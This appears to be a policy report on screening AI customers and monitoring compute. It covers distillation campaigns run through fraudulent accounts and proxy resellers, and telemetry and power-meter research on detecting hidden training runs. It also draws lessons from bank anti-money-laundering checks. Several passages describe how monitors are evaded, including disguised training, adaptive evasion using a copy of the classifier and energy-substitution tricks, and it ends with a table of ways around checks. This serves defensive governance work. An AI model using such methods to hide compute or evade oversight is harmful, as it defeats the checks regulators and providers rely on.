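Sellers lose revenue when they ban customers and profit when they detect violations late. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted them, according to the company's filing for a stock market listing, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). 袁 calculates that this amounts to between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion, on revenue of about $33 billion. 袁 assumes that users in China account for much of it, but the filing does not identify the customers, and the total covers every kind of violation.

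Anthropic expanded its detection in August and September and expects the share to fall, though it warned investors that some customers would return through replacement accounts. Giving up this much revenue voluntarily shows that Anthropic takes its rules seriously, but it is a lot to ask of a smaller competitor with no legal duty to do the same.

### Verified access to sensitive abilities

AI developers can loosen a model's restrictions for customers they have checked, so that it helps legitimate users with requests that would be dangerous from others. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal might both ask a model to find a way into the hospital's network.

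OpenAI screens users of its cybersecurity program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a whole team. Participants still may not steal data or test systems without permission. OpenAI's program for life-science researchers, introduced alongside GPT-5 in 2025, screens more closely, considering whether the institution's work is legitimate and how good its safety and security arrangements are. This comes closer to checking purpose than anything in ordinary cloud sign-up, and it is possible because the applicants are few and have laboratories, managers and publications that someone can look up.

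People setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited security research programs, educational accounts and startup organizations, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three.

### Catching copiers from their account data

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it by sending a model huge numbers of questions and collecting the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

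That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce without trying to copy anything, so a limit on each account would have caught very little. The individual requests were also unremarkable. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

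The first step is to work out which accounts belong together. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times, as if someone were spreading the load among them. The next step is to identify who is behind the accounts. Anthropic used IP addresses and the technical data that accompanies each request, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own systems. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff.

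| Developer | Exchanges | What tied the accounts to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A customer building an ordinary product would probably have tested the model for longer before moving so much work to it.

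Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and published its conclusions without the logs that would let outsiders check them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins, given how common distillation is. That is a fair question about whether copying is wrong, but it matters less for whether customer screening worked, because using false account details and gaining access from an unsupported region broke the rules whatever the users did with the answers.

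Other developers have described similar campaigns. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediaries to disguise where their requests came from. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

In all of these cases, the accounts passed the sign-up checks, and the developers learned who was behind them only by monitoring the accounts' activity. Many of the Claude accounts belonged to proxy services, businesses that buy access and resell it without permission. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic closed one account, the service opened another.

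### When another company's cloud sells the model

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* describes how the company also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, have their accounts with AWS and pay AWS, which runs the model on its own machines. Anthropic recommends Bedrock to customers who need AWS to be the only company that processes their data.

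That appeals to banks and government agencies, but it leaves the customer data and the knowledge needed to screen customers with different companies. AWS holds the customer's payment details, login records and requests, while Anthropic wrote the rules about regions and ownership and knows best what an attempt to copy its model looks like. On a second service, Claude Platform on AWS, customers sign up through AWS but must also set up an organization with Anthropic, so Anthropic has its own account record.

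Some of an AI developer's rules also apply by contract to customers who buy through another company. Anthropic (2024) restricted customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud to countries Anthropic supports and barred them from training competing models. Its terms for customers of Carahsoft, a reseller, include the same duty to help verify identity as its direct contracts. A contract can give Anthropic the right to question a customer, but Anthropic first needs a reason to ask, and the evidence may be in another company's logs.

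Copiers use proxy services that spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and third-party clouds, so no one company sees all of it. If a copier divides 600 accounts equally among Anthropic, Amazon and Google, each company sees only 200 and can't tell from its own records that a card used on one service paid for accounts on the other two. Anthropic now shares technical indicators of such campaigns with cloud companies and other AI developers, but none of them is required to reply.

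## What can a provider see of a customer's AI work?

A cloud company knows which chips a customer has rented and for how long, and it can measure how much electricity the chips use and how much data they exchange. It doesn't normally read the customer's code or data, so it doesn't know for certain whether the customer is training a model, or which model. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that usage data would probably be enough to recognize a very large training run and estimate its size. Researchers have since tested parts of this on real chips, mostly one to eight at a time. They can usually recognize training when nobody tries to hide it, and often when somebody does, but none of their tests covers a frontier-sized cluster that runs both training and inference (the use of a finished model).

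### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, and read the privacy policies of several. They found that providers already collect most of the useful signals, to bill customers and keep the machines running.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | Chip type and number, hours, storage volume, data sent in and out | Yes | Hardly at all |
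| Cluster | Network layout, power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, usually by running more slowly |
| Machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, usually by running more slowly |
| Workload | Code, training data, model size, test results | No | Does not arise |

The network layout can rule out some uses, since large training runs need fast links between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests wiring chips into small groups with slow links between the groups. This would still let the chips answer users' questions but could make a large training run 100 times slower. A provider knows its own wiring, so it can tell which customers have machines suitable for frontier training.

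A provider can learn less from a customer's use of storage. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and developers save copies regularly during training. A provider that bills for storage would notice a customer writing 800 gigabytes every few hours, but it can't tell a model from a film archive without opening the files.

### What the rental arrangement changes

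On a virtual machine (a slice of a physical computer), the provider runs the software layer beneath the customer's operating system and can take some measurements there that the customer can't alter. But for heavy AI work, providers often give the customer's virtual machine direct access to whole chips, and the customer's own software then reads the chips' counters.

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets the entire computer and can install its own operating system. A dishonest customer could then forge any reading that passes through that system. The provider still controls the power supply and usually the network switches, so it can measure power use and usually network traffic from outside the computer.

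A landlord who leases out a whole building knows much less. If the tenant installs 20,000 H100s, the landlord's electricity bill shows a load of about 28 megawatts, including cooling. The landlord may not know which chips are inside or how the tenant has connected them.

With a managed AI service, the provider's own software runs the model. If a customer uploads a billion tokens to fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters, the provider knows both numbers and can calculate that the job takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations. But some companies use "managed" for a service that only prepares the machines. The provider of such a service may not know how many training jobs a customer is running.

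### How close can the provider get to a FLOP count?

Suppose a customer reserves 20,000 H100s for 120 days, which is 10,368,000 seconds. Training might achieve anything from 20% to 60% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, so the formula for training compute gives a range:

$$20{,}000 \times (989.5 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.2 \times 10{,}368{,}000 \approx 4.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

$$20{,}000 \times (989.5 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.6 \times 10{,}368{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

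The customer crosses the 10^26 threshold only if the chips average more than about 49% of their peak speed, and the provider can't tell from the reservation whether they do. If the customer trains with 8-bit numbers, that figure drops to about 24%.

Measurements from the chips can narrow the estimate of how much computation a customer did. The "GPU utilization" figure in Nvidia's software is a poor measure because it gives only the share of time the chip was doing anything at all. It can be 100% while the chip works at 30% of its peak speed. Counters for the circuits that do matrix arithmetic give a much closer estimate, though some of the operations they record may be repeated or wasted work.

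Even a perfect count of operations adds together everything the customer ran. A total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, from chips averaging 55% of peak, could be one reportable run or two smaller ones that aren't reportable. A customer might also stop a run and resume it a week later from saved weights. The provider would have to look at the files or ask the customer to find out whether the second job continued the first.

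A provider could meter electricity instead of reading chip counters, since a meter works without the customer's cooperation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how tightly an energy reading can bound the number of operations a chip has performed. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format but also on the values being processed. Arithmetic on zeros, for example, uses less energy because it switches fewer transistors.

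They then ran the same declared work twice, using the same total energy. In the honest run, they used numbers that take a lot of energy to process. In the cheating run, they used numbers that take less, and put the saved energy into hidden 8-bit work equal to as much as 41% of what the chip could have done in the declared format. Their worst-case calculation gives 116%, which is possible because 8-bit work runs faster than the declared 16-bit work.

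The worst case falls to about 6% if an inspector can rerun the declared work and several other conditions hold. One condition is knowing the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet check reliably from outside. The 116% figure also overstates the danger from secret frontier training, because Kimpson and colleagues don't think developers can train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. If hidden work is limited to 16-bit numbers, the worst case is 66%, which is still far too loose to enforce a threshold against a dishonest operator.

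### How training differs from other work

In a large training run, the chips compute for a fraction of a second, exchange results, update the model and start again, often about once a second. Power draw falls by roughly 30% during the exchange. Each chip exchanges data with the same other chips throughout the run, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet.

Inference is less regular than training because it depends on when users send requests. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while producing the answer mostly requires moving data in and out of memory. Requests and answers pass steadily over the cluster's outside connections. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token because the chips must also calculate how to adjust each parameter.

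Scientific computing varies more. A climate simulation can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, exchange data among them at regular intervals and send almost nothing outside, much like a training run. Such programs often need 32-bit or 64-bit precision, which AI developers mostly avoid, so counters that distinguish number formats may help a provider tell the two apart when power and traffic data don't.

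The differences between training and inference may shrink. Running a model over millions of documents overnight can produce a steady cycle like that of training, even with no users. During post-training, chips can spend much of their time generating answers, which looks like inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classification depends on training and inference remaining distinct. Some developers also exchange results less often during training. INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet in 2024, exchanged them only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), so a monitor looking for a one-second rhythm in network traffic would not find it.

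### Experiments with network traffic and chip readings

Early tests used cooperative conditions. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provided labelled recordings of chip activity from more than 3,000 jobs, and classifiers trained on them distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial clouds, where software and hardware vary far more. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each error led to a false report to a regulator.

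A provider can learn a lot about a customer's AI work from network traffic. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several Huawei Cloud employees, describes software that has been used commercially since October 2024 to diagnose slow jobs on a large training platform. The platform's customers don't share their settings, so the software uses only the sender, receiver, size and timing of each transfer, which network switches already record.

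Software described by Jiang and colleagues puts any two chips that exchange data into the same group, then merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. Each resulting group is one training job. The software then uses the sizes of the transfers to work out how the customer has divided the model and data among the chips. Jiang and colleagues report that one minute of traffic was enough to identify every job correctly, and that the software reconstructed the timing of training steps with an error below 0.3%.

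A provider could use this method to tell whether 20,000 chips are training one model or several. The method doesn't show that traffic alone can separate training from inference, because the platform is for training language models.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine readings that Nvidia chips supply every second, including power, temperature and memory use, can distinguish AI training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 programs on nine chip models. Some programs trained language models with 70 billion parameters, while others mined cryptocurrency or rendered video. Their classifier, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

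The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of the 30-second samples of other work as training. At that rate, a provider checking 1,000 chips every 30 seconds would get about 88,000 false alarms a day. Averaging the results over many chips and hours would remove most of these false alarms if the errors were random. It would help much less if the errors were concentrated in one type of legitimate work, because a customer doing that work would set off the alarm every day.

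Accuracy also depended on which chips' recordings were used to build the classifiers. Classifiers built from recordings of a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-center chips. When Rahman and Tajdari used recordings from eight chip models and tested on the ninth, accuracy was above 99%, though these tests included no disguised training.

They then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier. They slowed training down, mixed it with inference and made it resemble cryptocurrency mining. The classifier caught an average of 95.2% of new disguises designed without knowledge of how it worked, and between 43% and 87% of those designed with that knowledge. In one of the latter attacks, the evader ran a copy of the classifier and switched to other work whenever the copy's output began to indicate training. Detection was highest, at 99.6% or more, when the disguised training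 was spread over several chips, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips.

All these results assume the readings are genuine. That is reasonable if the provider controls the software that collects them, but not if a bare-metal customer does. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a chip responds to small test tasks, because other work on the chip causes delays. The method doesn't depend on the manufacturer's counters or trusted firmware, but it gives only statistical signs that the chip is busy.

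### Experiments with power meters

A sensor on the power cable avoids forged readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cable of a single H200 GPU and took 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy for models that were not in its training data.

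The disguise that was hardest to detect involved training only a small set of added parameters and hiding those brief updates among long stretches of inference. A classifier trained on the other three disguises caught it between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a check for the short dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98%. The four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a disguised 90-day run would take between 125 and 290 days on the same chips.

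*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learned what the operator's declared work looked like and flagged everything else, rather than looking for training. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of training samples, including five kinds of disguised training. It also caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within inference, typically after three seconds.

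An alarm shows that the customer is running undeclared work, but not that the work is training. A customer who switched from a chatbot to a climate simulation would also set it off. The monitor can also fail without warning. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and still raised no alarms on honest work. Kimpson therefore recommends supervising the recordings and testing the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

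Putting a probe on each of 20,000 chips would be a large undertaking. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using a single meter for the whole site. The method detects the roughly once-a-second cycle that training produces in power use, and tracks it as its speed drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an electricity meter that records a total every 15 minutes would not work.

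The best disguise the researchers found was to vary how much work the chips did between updates. It escaped notice in 73% of five-minute samples but only 13% of day-long runs, and in a small training test it required 93% more computing to reach the same result. A large battery between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the cycle in power use, and some operators may install one anyway to protect the grid. Until someone repeats the experiment on a real data center, these figures are better treated as a reason to build the meter than as estimates of its error rate.

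### What encryption during use hides and proves

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the data to compute with it. Confidential computing protects the data during computation too, by processing it in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the provider's administrators can't read. Nvidia's data-center chips have offered this since the H100.

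A provider can still measure the customer's chip-hours, power draw and traffic volume, but it may lose access to detailed performance counters. Nvidia's chips turn these off in the normal confidential mode because an attacker could use them to work out what the customer is computing. A law that required providers to count operations could therefore conflict with the settings that cautious customers prefer.

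The same technology offers a way around the conflict, because it lets a customer prove an agreed fact and keep everything else secret. A count of training operations might work like this:

1. The customer and provider agree on a program that counts operations.
2. The customer loads it into the sealed area together with its training code.
3. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
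4. The provider checks the signature and confirms that the counting program is the agreed one.
5. The program releases a total, such as 8 × 10^25, and nothing about the model.

Heim and colleagues suggested that customers could similarly prove which data they had used or how a model had scored on a safety test. In 2024 nobody had fully tested such methods in production, and work on proving facts about training was less advanced than work on auditing finished models. A proof also covers only the chips that take part, so the provider would need to compare the number of chips reporting with the number billed.

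In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment and physical access to a server to steal the keys behind these proofs. A cloud customer normally has no such access, but a developer that trains in its own data center does.

Inspectors could also record data outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link between a data center and the outside world and store fingerprints of the traffic. An inspector could later rerun a sample of the declared inference on separate machines and check that the results matched the stored fingerprints. Devices on the links inside a cluster could capture more, but installing them would probably involve substantial difficulties, especially between individual chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*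 (2025).

### Which duties could a provider carry out?

A provider that rents out virtual machines or bare metal can report reserved capacity today using only its inventory and billing records. The 2026 remote access rule already relies on this kind of information. If an operator leases out only the building, the reporting duty would have to fall on the tenant that owns the machines.

Providers can also estimate FLOP, as long as the law accepts a range. The simplest rule would use the upper limit, which assumes that the chips always run at peak speed. On that assumption, the 20,000 H100s in the example reach 10^26 operations on day 59, and the provider could then ask the customer for its own count. This rule would also flag customers who only run finished models, but they could say so and let the provider check. A rule shouldn't hold the provider responsible for an exact figure, because that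 would depend on counters the provider may not control.

Providers can identify training well enough to justify asking a customer questions. Heim and colleagues proposed that providers collect sample recordings on each type of cluster large enough for frontier work, and use them to check what customers say they are running. The 2026 experiments make this proposal more credible than when it was published, particularly for customers who aren't trying to hide what they run. The experiments don't justify cutting off a customer because of an alarm. They also don't help providers apply the remote access rule's exception for recommender systems, since none was designed to distinguish a recommender system from a language model.

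Providers have no comparable way to judge whether a model is dangerous. If one developer trained a model on legal documents and another trained one on virus genomes, using the same chips for the same number of days, their bills and power readings could be nearly identical. Someone has to test the finished models to find the difference. Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove to its provider that its model got a particular score on a particular test, but experts would still have to choose the test and decide what score is acceptable.

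## What does bank customer screening teach?

Banks can see every payment a customer makes but usually not how the customer earned the money, much as a cloud company can count chip-hours without knowing what model they produced. American banks have had to report on their customers since the 1970s, and the 2024 cloud proposal took terms such as "customer identification program" and "beneficial owner" from the banking rules. The banks' reports often help investigators who already have a suspect, but they seldom start an investigation, and nobody has shown that they stop much crime.

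### From opening an account to filing a report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments require banks to help the government detect money laundering. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, enforces the act and collects the reports banks file under it.

When a furniture importer opens a business account, the bank has to verify the identity of the company, each person who owns at least 25% of it, and someone who controls it. In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat the ownership check each time a company opens another account, as Flashner explains in *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*. A rule proposed on November 17 would make the change permanent, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026).

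Software then monitors the account and flags odd transactions for an employee, such as a furniture importer wiring money to a jeweler. If the employee can't find an innocent explanation and the transaction involves $5,000 or more, the bank generally files a suspicious activity report without telling the customer. The bank must also report any cash deposit above $10,000, even if nothing about it seems suspicious.

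A bank that neglects these duties can face large fines. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank.

### Who uses the reports?

About 335,000 banks, casinos and other businesses file with FinCEN. In fiscal year 2025 they sent it 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

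The cost is uncertain. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites an estimate of $59 billion a year by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products. Banks and their regulator disagree on how long one suspicious activity report takes. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, while a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, found 21.41, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. For 4.8 million reports, those estimates imply about 5,000 and 51,000 full-time jobs, respectively.

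The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. No equally good figure exists for suspicious activity reports. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 banks, *Getting to Effectiveness*, the median bank that tracked follow-up by investigators reported it for 4% of its 2017 suspicious activity reports. That probably understates their use, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. FinCEN receives limited data on what investigators do with the reports, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*.

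The best numbers come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing. Anthony estimates that this amounts to about 275 investigations, which seems to cover only those that began with a suspicious activity report. Including the other filings would raise the figure to about 308, still very few compared with 28.7 million filings of all kinds. The estimate leaves out other agencies. The FBI arrested 5,957 people connected to reports that year, but FinCEN doesn't say how many FBI cases began with a report.

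Anthony argues that if the reports are useful mainly after police suspect someone, police should get a warrant for the bank's records instead. A defender of the reports could answer that police first need to know which of thousands of banks to ask, but FinCEN also has a procedure for finding that out. In fiscal year 2025, it sent the names of 6,883 suspects to almost 14,000 institutions and got 64,259 positive responses.

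In computing, officials could ask the same question of the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips. This strengthens Heim and colleagues' case for relying mainly on record keeping.

### How much criminal money does the system stop?

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities probably seized or froze around 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, later estimated that European countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits.

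Both percentages depend on a guess about how much criminal money exists. If the true total is twice the estimate, the share intercepted is half as large. Defenders of the system point out that it has aims other than seizing money. It may deter some criminals, make laundering more expensive for others and supply evidence for trials, but these benefits are as hard to measure as the total amount of criminal money.

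Some people who have helped run the bank screening system doubt that it works. David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became a box-ticking exercise.

The results are better when someone reports a particular theft quickly. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds through a FinCEN program, and the program's partners froze half of the money.

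### Researchers pose as suspicious customers

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether businesses make the checks that international rules call for. They wrote to firms that set up companies for other people and asked for a shell company, which is a company with no real business. A shell company can hold a bank account, so it is useful to a criminal if nobody can trace its owner.

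The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, randomly choosing which version each firm received. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. In others, the consultant was, for example, an Uzbek who advised on government contracts or a Lebanese citizen who worked with Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails included an offer to pay extra for confidentiality, and some mentioned the international rules and the penalties for breaking them. In nearly all the emails, the consultant asked what identity documents the firm required.

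Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. Mentioning the rules or penalties did not make firms more likely to comply. The supposed terrorist got fewer replies than the Norwegian, but the firms that replied were no more careful about documents. Firms responded to 18.9% of emails by asking for certified documents, and offering extra money reduced that share to 14.2%.

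Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as Britain and the United States. In the American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, and only 10 of 1,722 asked for notarized ones. Firms in several countries that regulate them complied almost perfectly, so the checks can work when regulators supervise the firms.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of approaches produced an offer with no identification, up from 8.7% a decade earlier. On average, a customer had to try 10 firms to get such an offer, down from 11. The two groups of firms were different, so the small increase may mean nothing, but there is no sign of improvement after ten years of stricter rules.

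Small cloud resellers have more in common with these firms than large banks do. The resellers are numerous, often foreign, and earn little from each customer. A regulator could learn more about whether a reseller checks customers at all by sending it a fake one than by reading the written program that the 2024 cloud proposal would have required.

### The American register of company owners

Most US states let people form a company without disclosing who owns it. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The register opened in January 2024. In March 2025, after several lawsuits, FinCEN exempted all American companies, cutting the number that had to report from about 32.5 million to 124,000, according to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026).

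FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information it held about Americans (U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the change a victory for small businesses. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27 to restore the reporting duty and stop the deletion. It was unclear whether deletion had already begun (Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*). The states say FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027 (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026)).

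Banks still have to identify the owners of their corporate customers, as Sanneh (2026) notes in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, but they can no longer expect to check the answers against FinCEN's ownership register. The act would have let a bank look up a customer there with the customer's consent, but FinCEN never gave banks access. By March 2026 it had opened the register to only six law enforcement agencies and one Treasury office, apart from its own staff.

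A cloud company would be in a worse position than a bank. Suppose a Delaware company wants to rent 5,000 H100s and says its only owner is an American in Dover. The provider can confirm that the company exists, but Delaware's public records won't show who owns it. If the real owner lives in Shenzhen, the federal register won't show that either, because the exemption for American companies also covers their foreign owners. The Corporate Transparency Act never gave cloud companies access to the register, though a later law could have added them or let officials check a provider's files against it.

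A register of owners is reliable only if someone checks the entries. For years, Britain's public register required no proof of identity, and one listed owner was a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began phasing in compulsory identity checks in November 2025.

### Why banks report too much and turn people away

A bank can face a penalty for missing a suspicious transaction, but US law protects it from lawsuits over the reports it files. Banks therefore file when in doubt, a practice known as defensive reporting. In Adams and Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a former IRS agent recalls that many reports in the field were based largely on cash activity and thresholds.

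Dollar thresholds that don't rise with inflation increase the number of reports. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from the 1970s. Doubling it and the threshold for suspicious activity reports would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO. Fixed thresholds for training runs go out of date even faster.

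Regulators now want banks to focus on their riskiest customers. Under proposals from April and July 2026, regulators would punish "significant or systemic" failures and overlook technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

A bank can also avoid the problem by refusing a whole class of customers, which the industry calls de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a money transfer company on which many Somali families relied. Banks have an incentive to do this because, if an account earns $500 a year and one report takes 21 hours of staff time, a single false alarm can wipe out the profit. A cloud company could make the same calculation and refuse a small Malaysian startup with a Chinese shareholder, even if serving it is legal.

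### A million customers, or three hundred

Even a very good test produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a provider has a million customers and 100 of them are bad. Its test catches 95% of the bad customers and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will flag 95 bad customers and 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 good ones. The chance that a flagged customer is bad is

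$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

At 40 hours per investigation, the provider would need about 200 full-time employees to work through the alerts. It could run a second test on the flagged customers. If that test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, about 90 bad customers and 100 good ones would remain flagged. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because whatever caused one test to flag a good customer would often cause the other to do the same.

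Real screening can be much worse than this example. When the banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey compared customers and wire transfers with US sanctions lists, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million.

Now suppose the provider only has to examine 300 customers who rent very large clusters. At the same error rate, the test would wrongly flag about three of them. But the provider could skip the test and spend 40 hours on each customer, reading company records, calling the owners and asking what the chips are for. That would take 12,000 hours, or six employees working for a year. Doing the same for a million customers would take 20,000 employees.

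A few hundred customers is a plausible number for a threshold near 10^26 operations, given how few known models exceed it. It is probably too low for the 2026 remote access rule, because renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million at $2 an hour each, which many companies can afford. A good front company can also fool a careful review, and a customer can avoid the review by splitting a large order into small ones.

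### Where the comparison breaks down

Computing is easier to supervise than money in some ways. A regulator would deal with a handful of large providers, while FinCEN deals with 335,000 filers. A criminal can send money through four countries in an afternoon, but a cluster of 30,000 chips stays in one place and needs a large power supply. A report on a very large training run would resemble a bank's cash report, because a numerical threshold would trigger it rather than anyone's suspicion. With a few dozen such runs a year, officials could read every report.

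A suspicious training run is much harder to describe than a suspicious bank transaction. Money laundering involves the proceeds of a crime, and FinCEN regularly publishes descriptions of how particular criminals operate. It issued a dozen notices and analyses in fiscal year 2025, on subjects from fentanyl to Iranian oil. Training a large model is usually legal. BIS has published warning signs for companies that sell chips, but they are mostly about smuggling.

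Computing also has no agency like FinCEN. Banks' reports go into one database that 464 agencies can search, and FinCEN exchanges information with its counterparts abroad. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to share information with one another about suspected laundering. Cloud companies have no equivalent legal program for detecting a customer who uses several of them. The unit that Egan and Heim wanted in the Commerce Department could fill this role, but it would need staff who understand both chips and corporate ownership.

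Banks and regulators have had half a century to settle what the law allows. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's main reporting duties in 1974, and Congress has amended the act many times since. To require similar checks by companies that issue stablecoins, a kind of digital money, Congress passed a law treating them as financial institutions. Regulators proposed the detailed identification rules in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Congress has not passed a similar law for cloud companies.

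## How are the checks evaded, and how much do they stop?

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally rent advanced American chips abroad, so they seldom had to evade checks to use them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for organizations that cannot import the hardware. The 2026 remote access rule now requires a license for large rentals of this kind, which gives Chinese developers a reason to hide them.

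### Ways around a check

| Way around | Check that should catch it | What the check lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidiary or front company | Questions about headquarters and owners | A reliable register to compare the answers with |
| Reseller | The reseller's own customer checks | A view of the final customer |
| False identity | Documents and payment details | Proof of who is behind the person |
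| Order split among providers | A total of each customer's use | Anyone who sees every provider's records |
| Provider outside the rule | Licenses for the chips it buys | Authority over chips and sites the rule does not cover |
| Privately owned chips | Export licenses and inspections | Knowledge of what happens after the inspector leaves |

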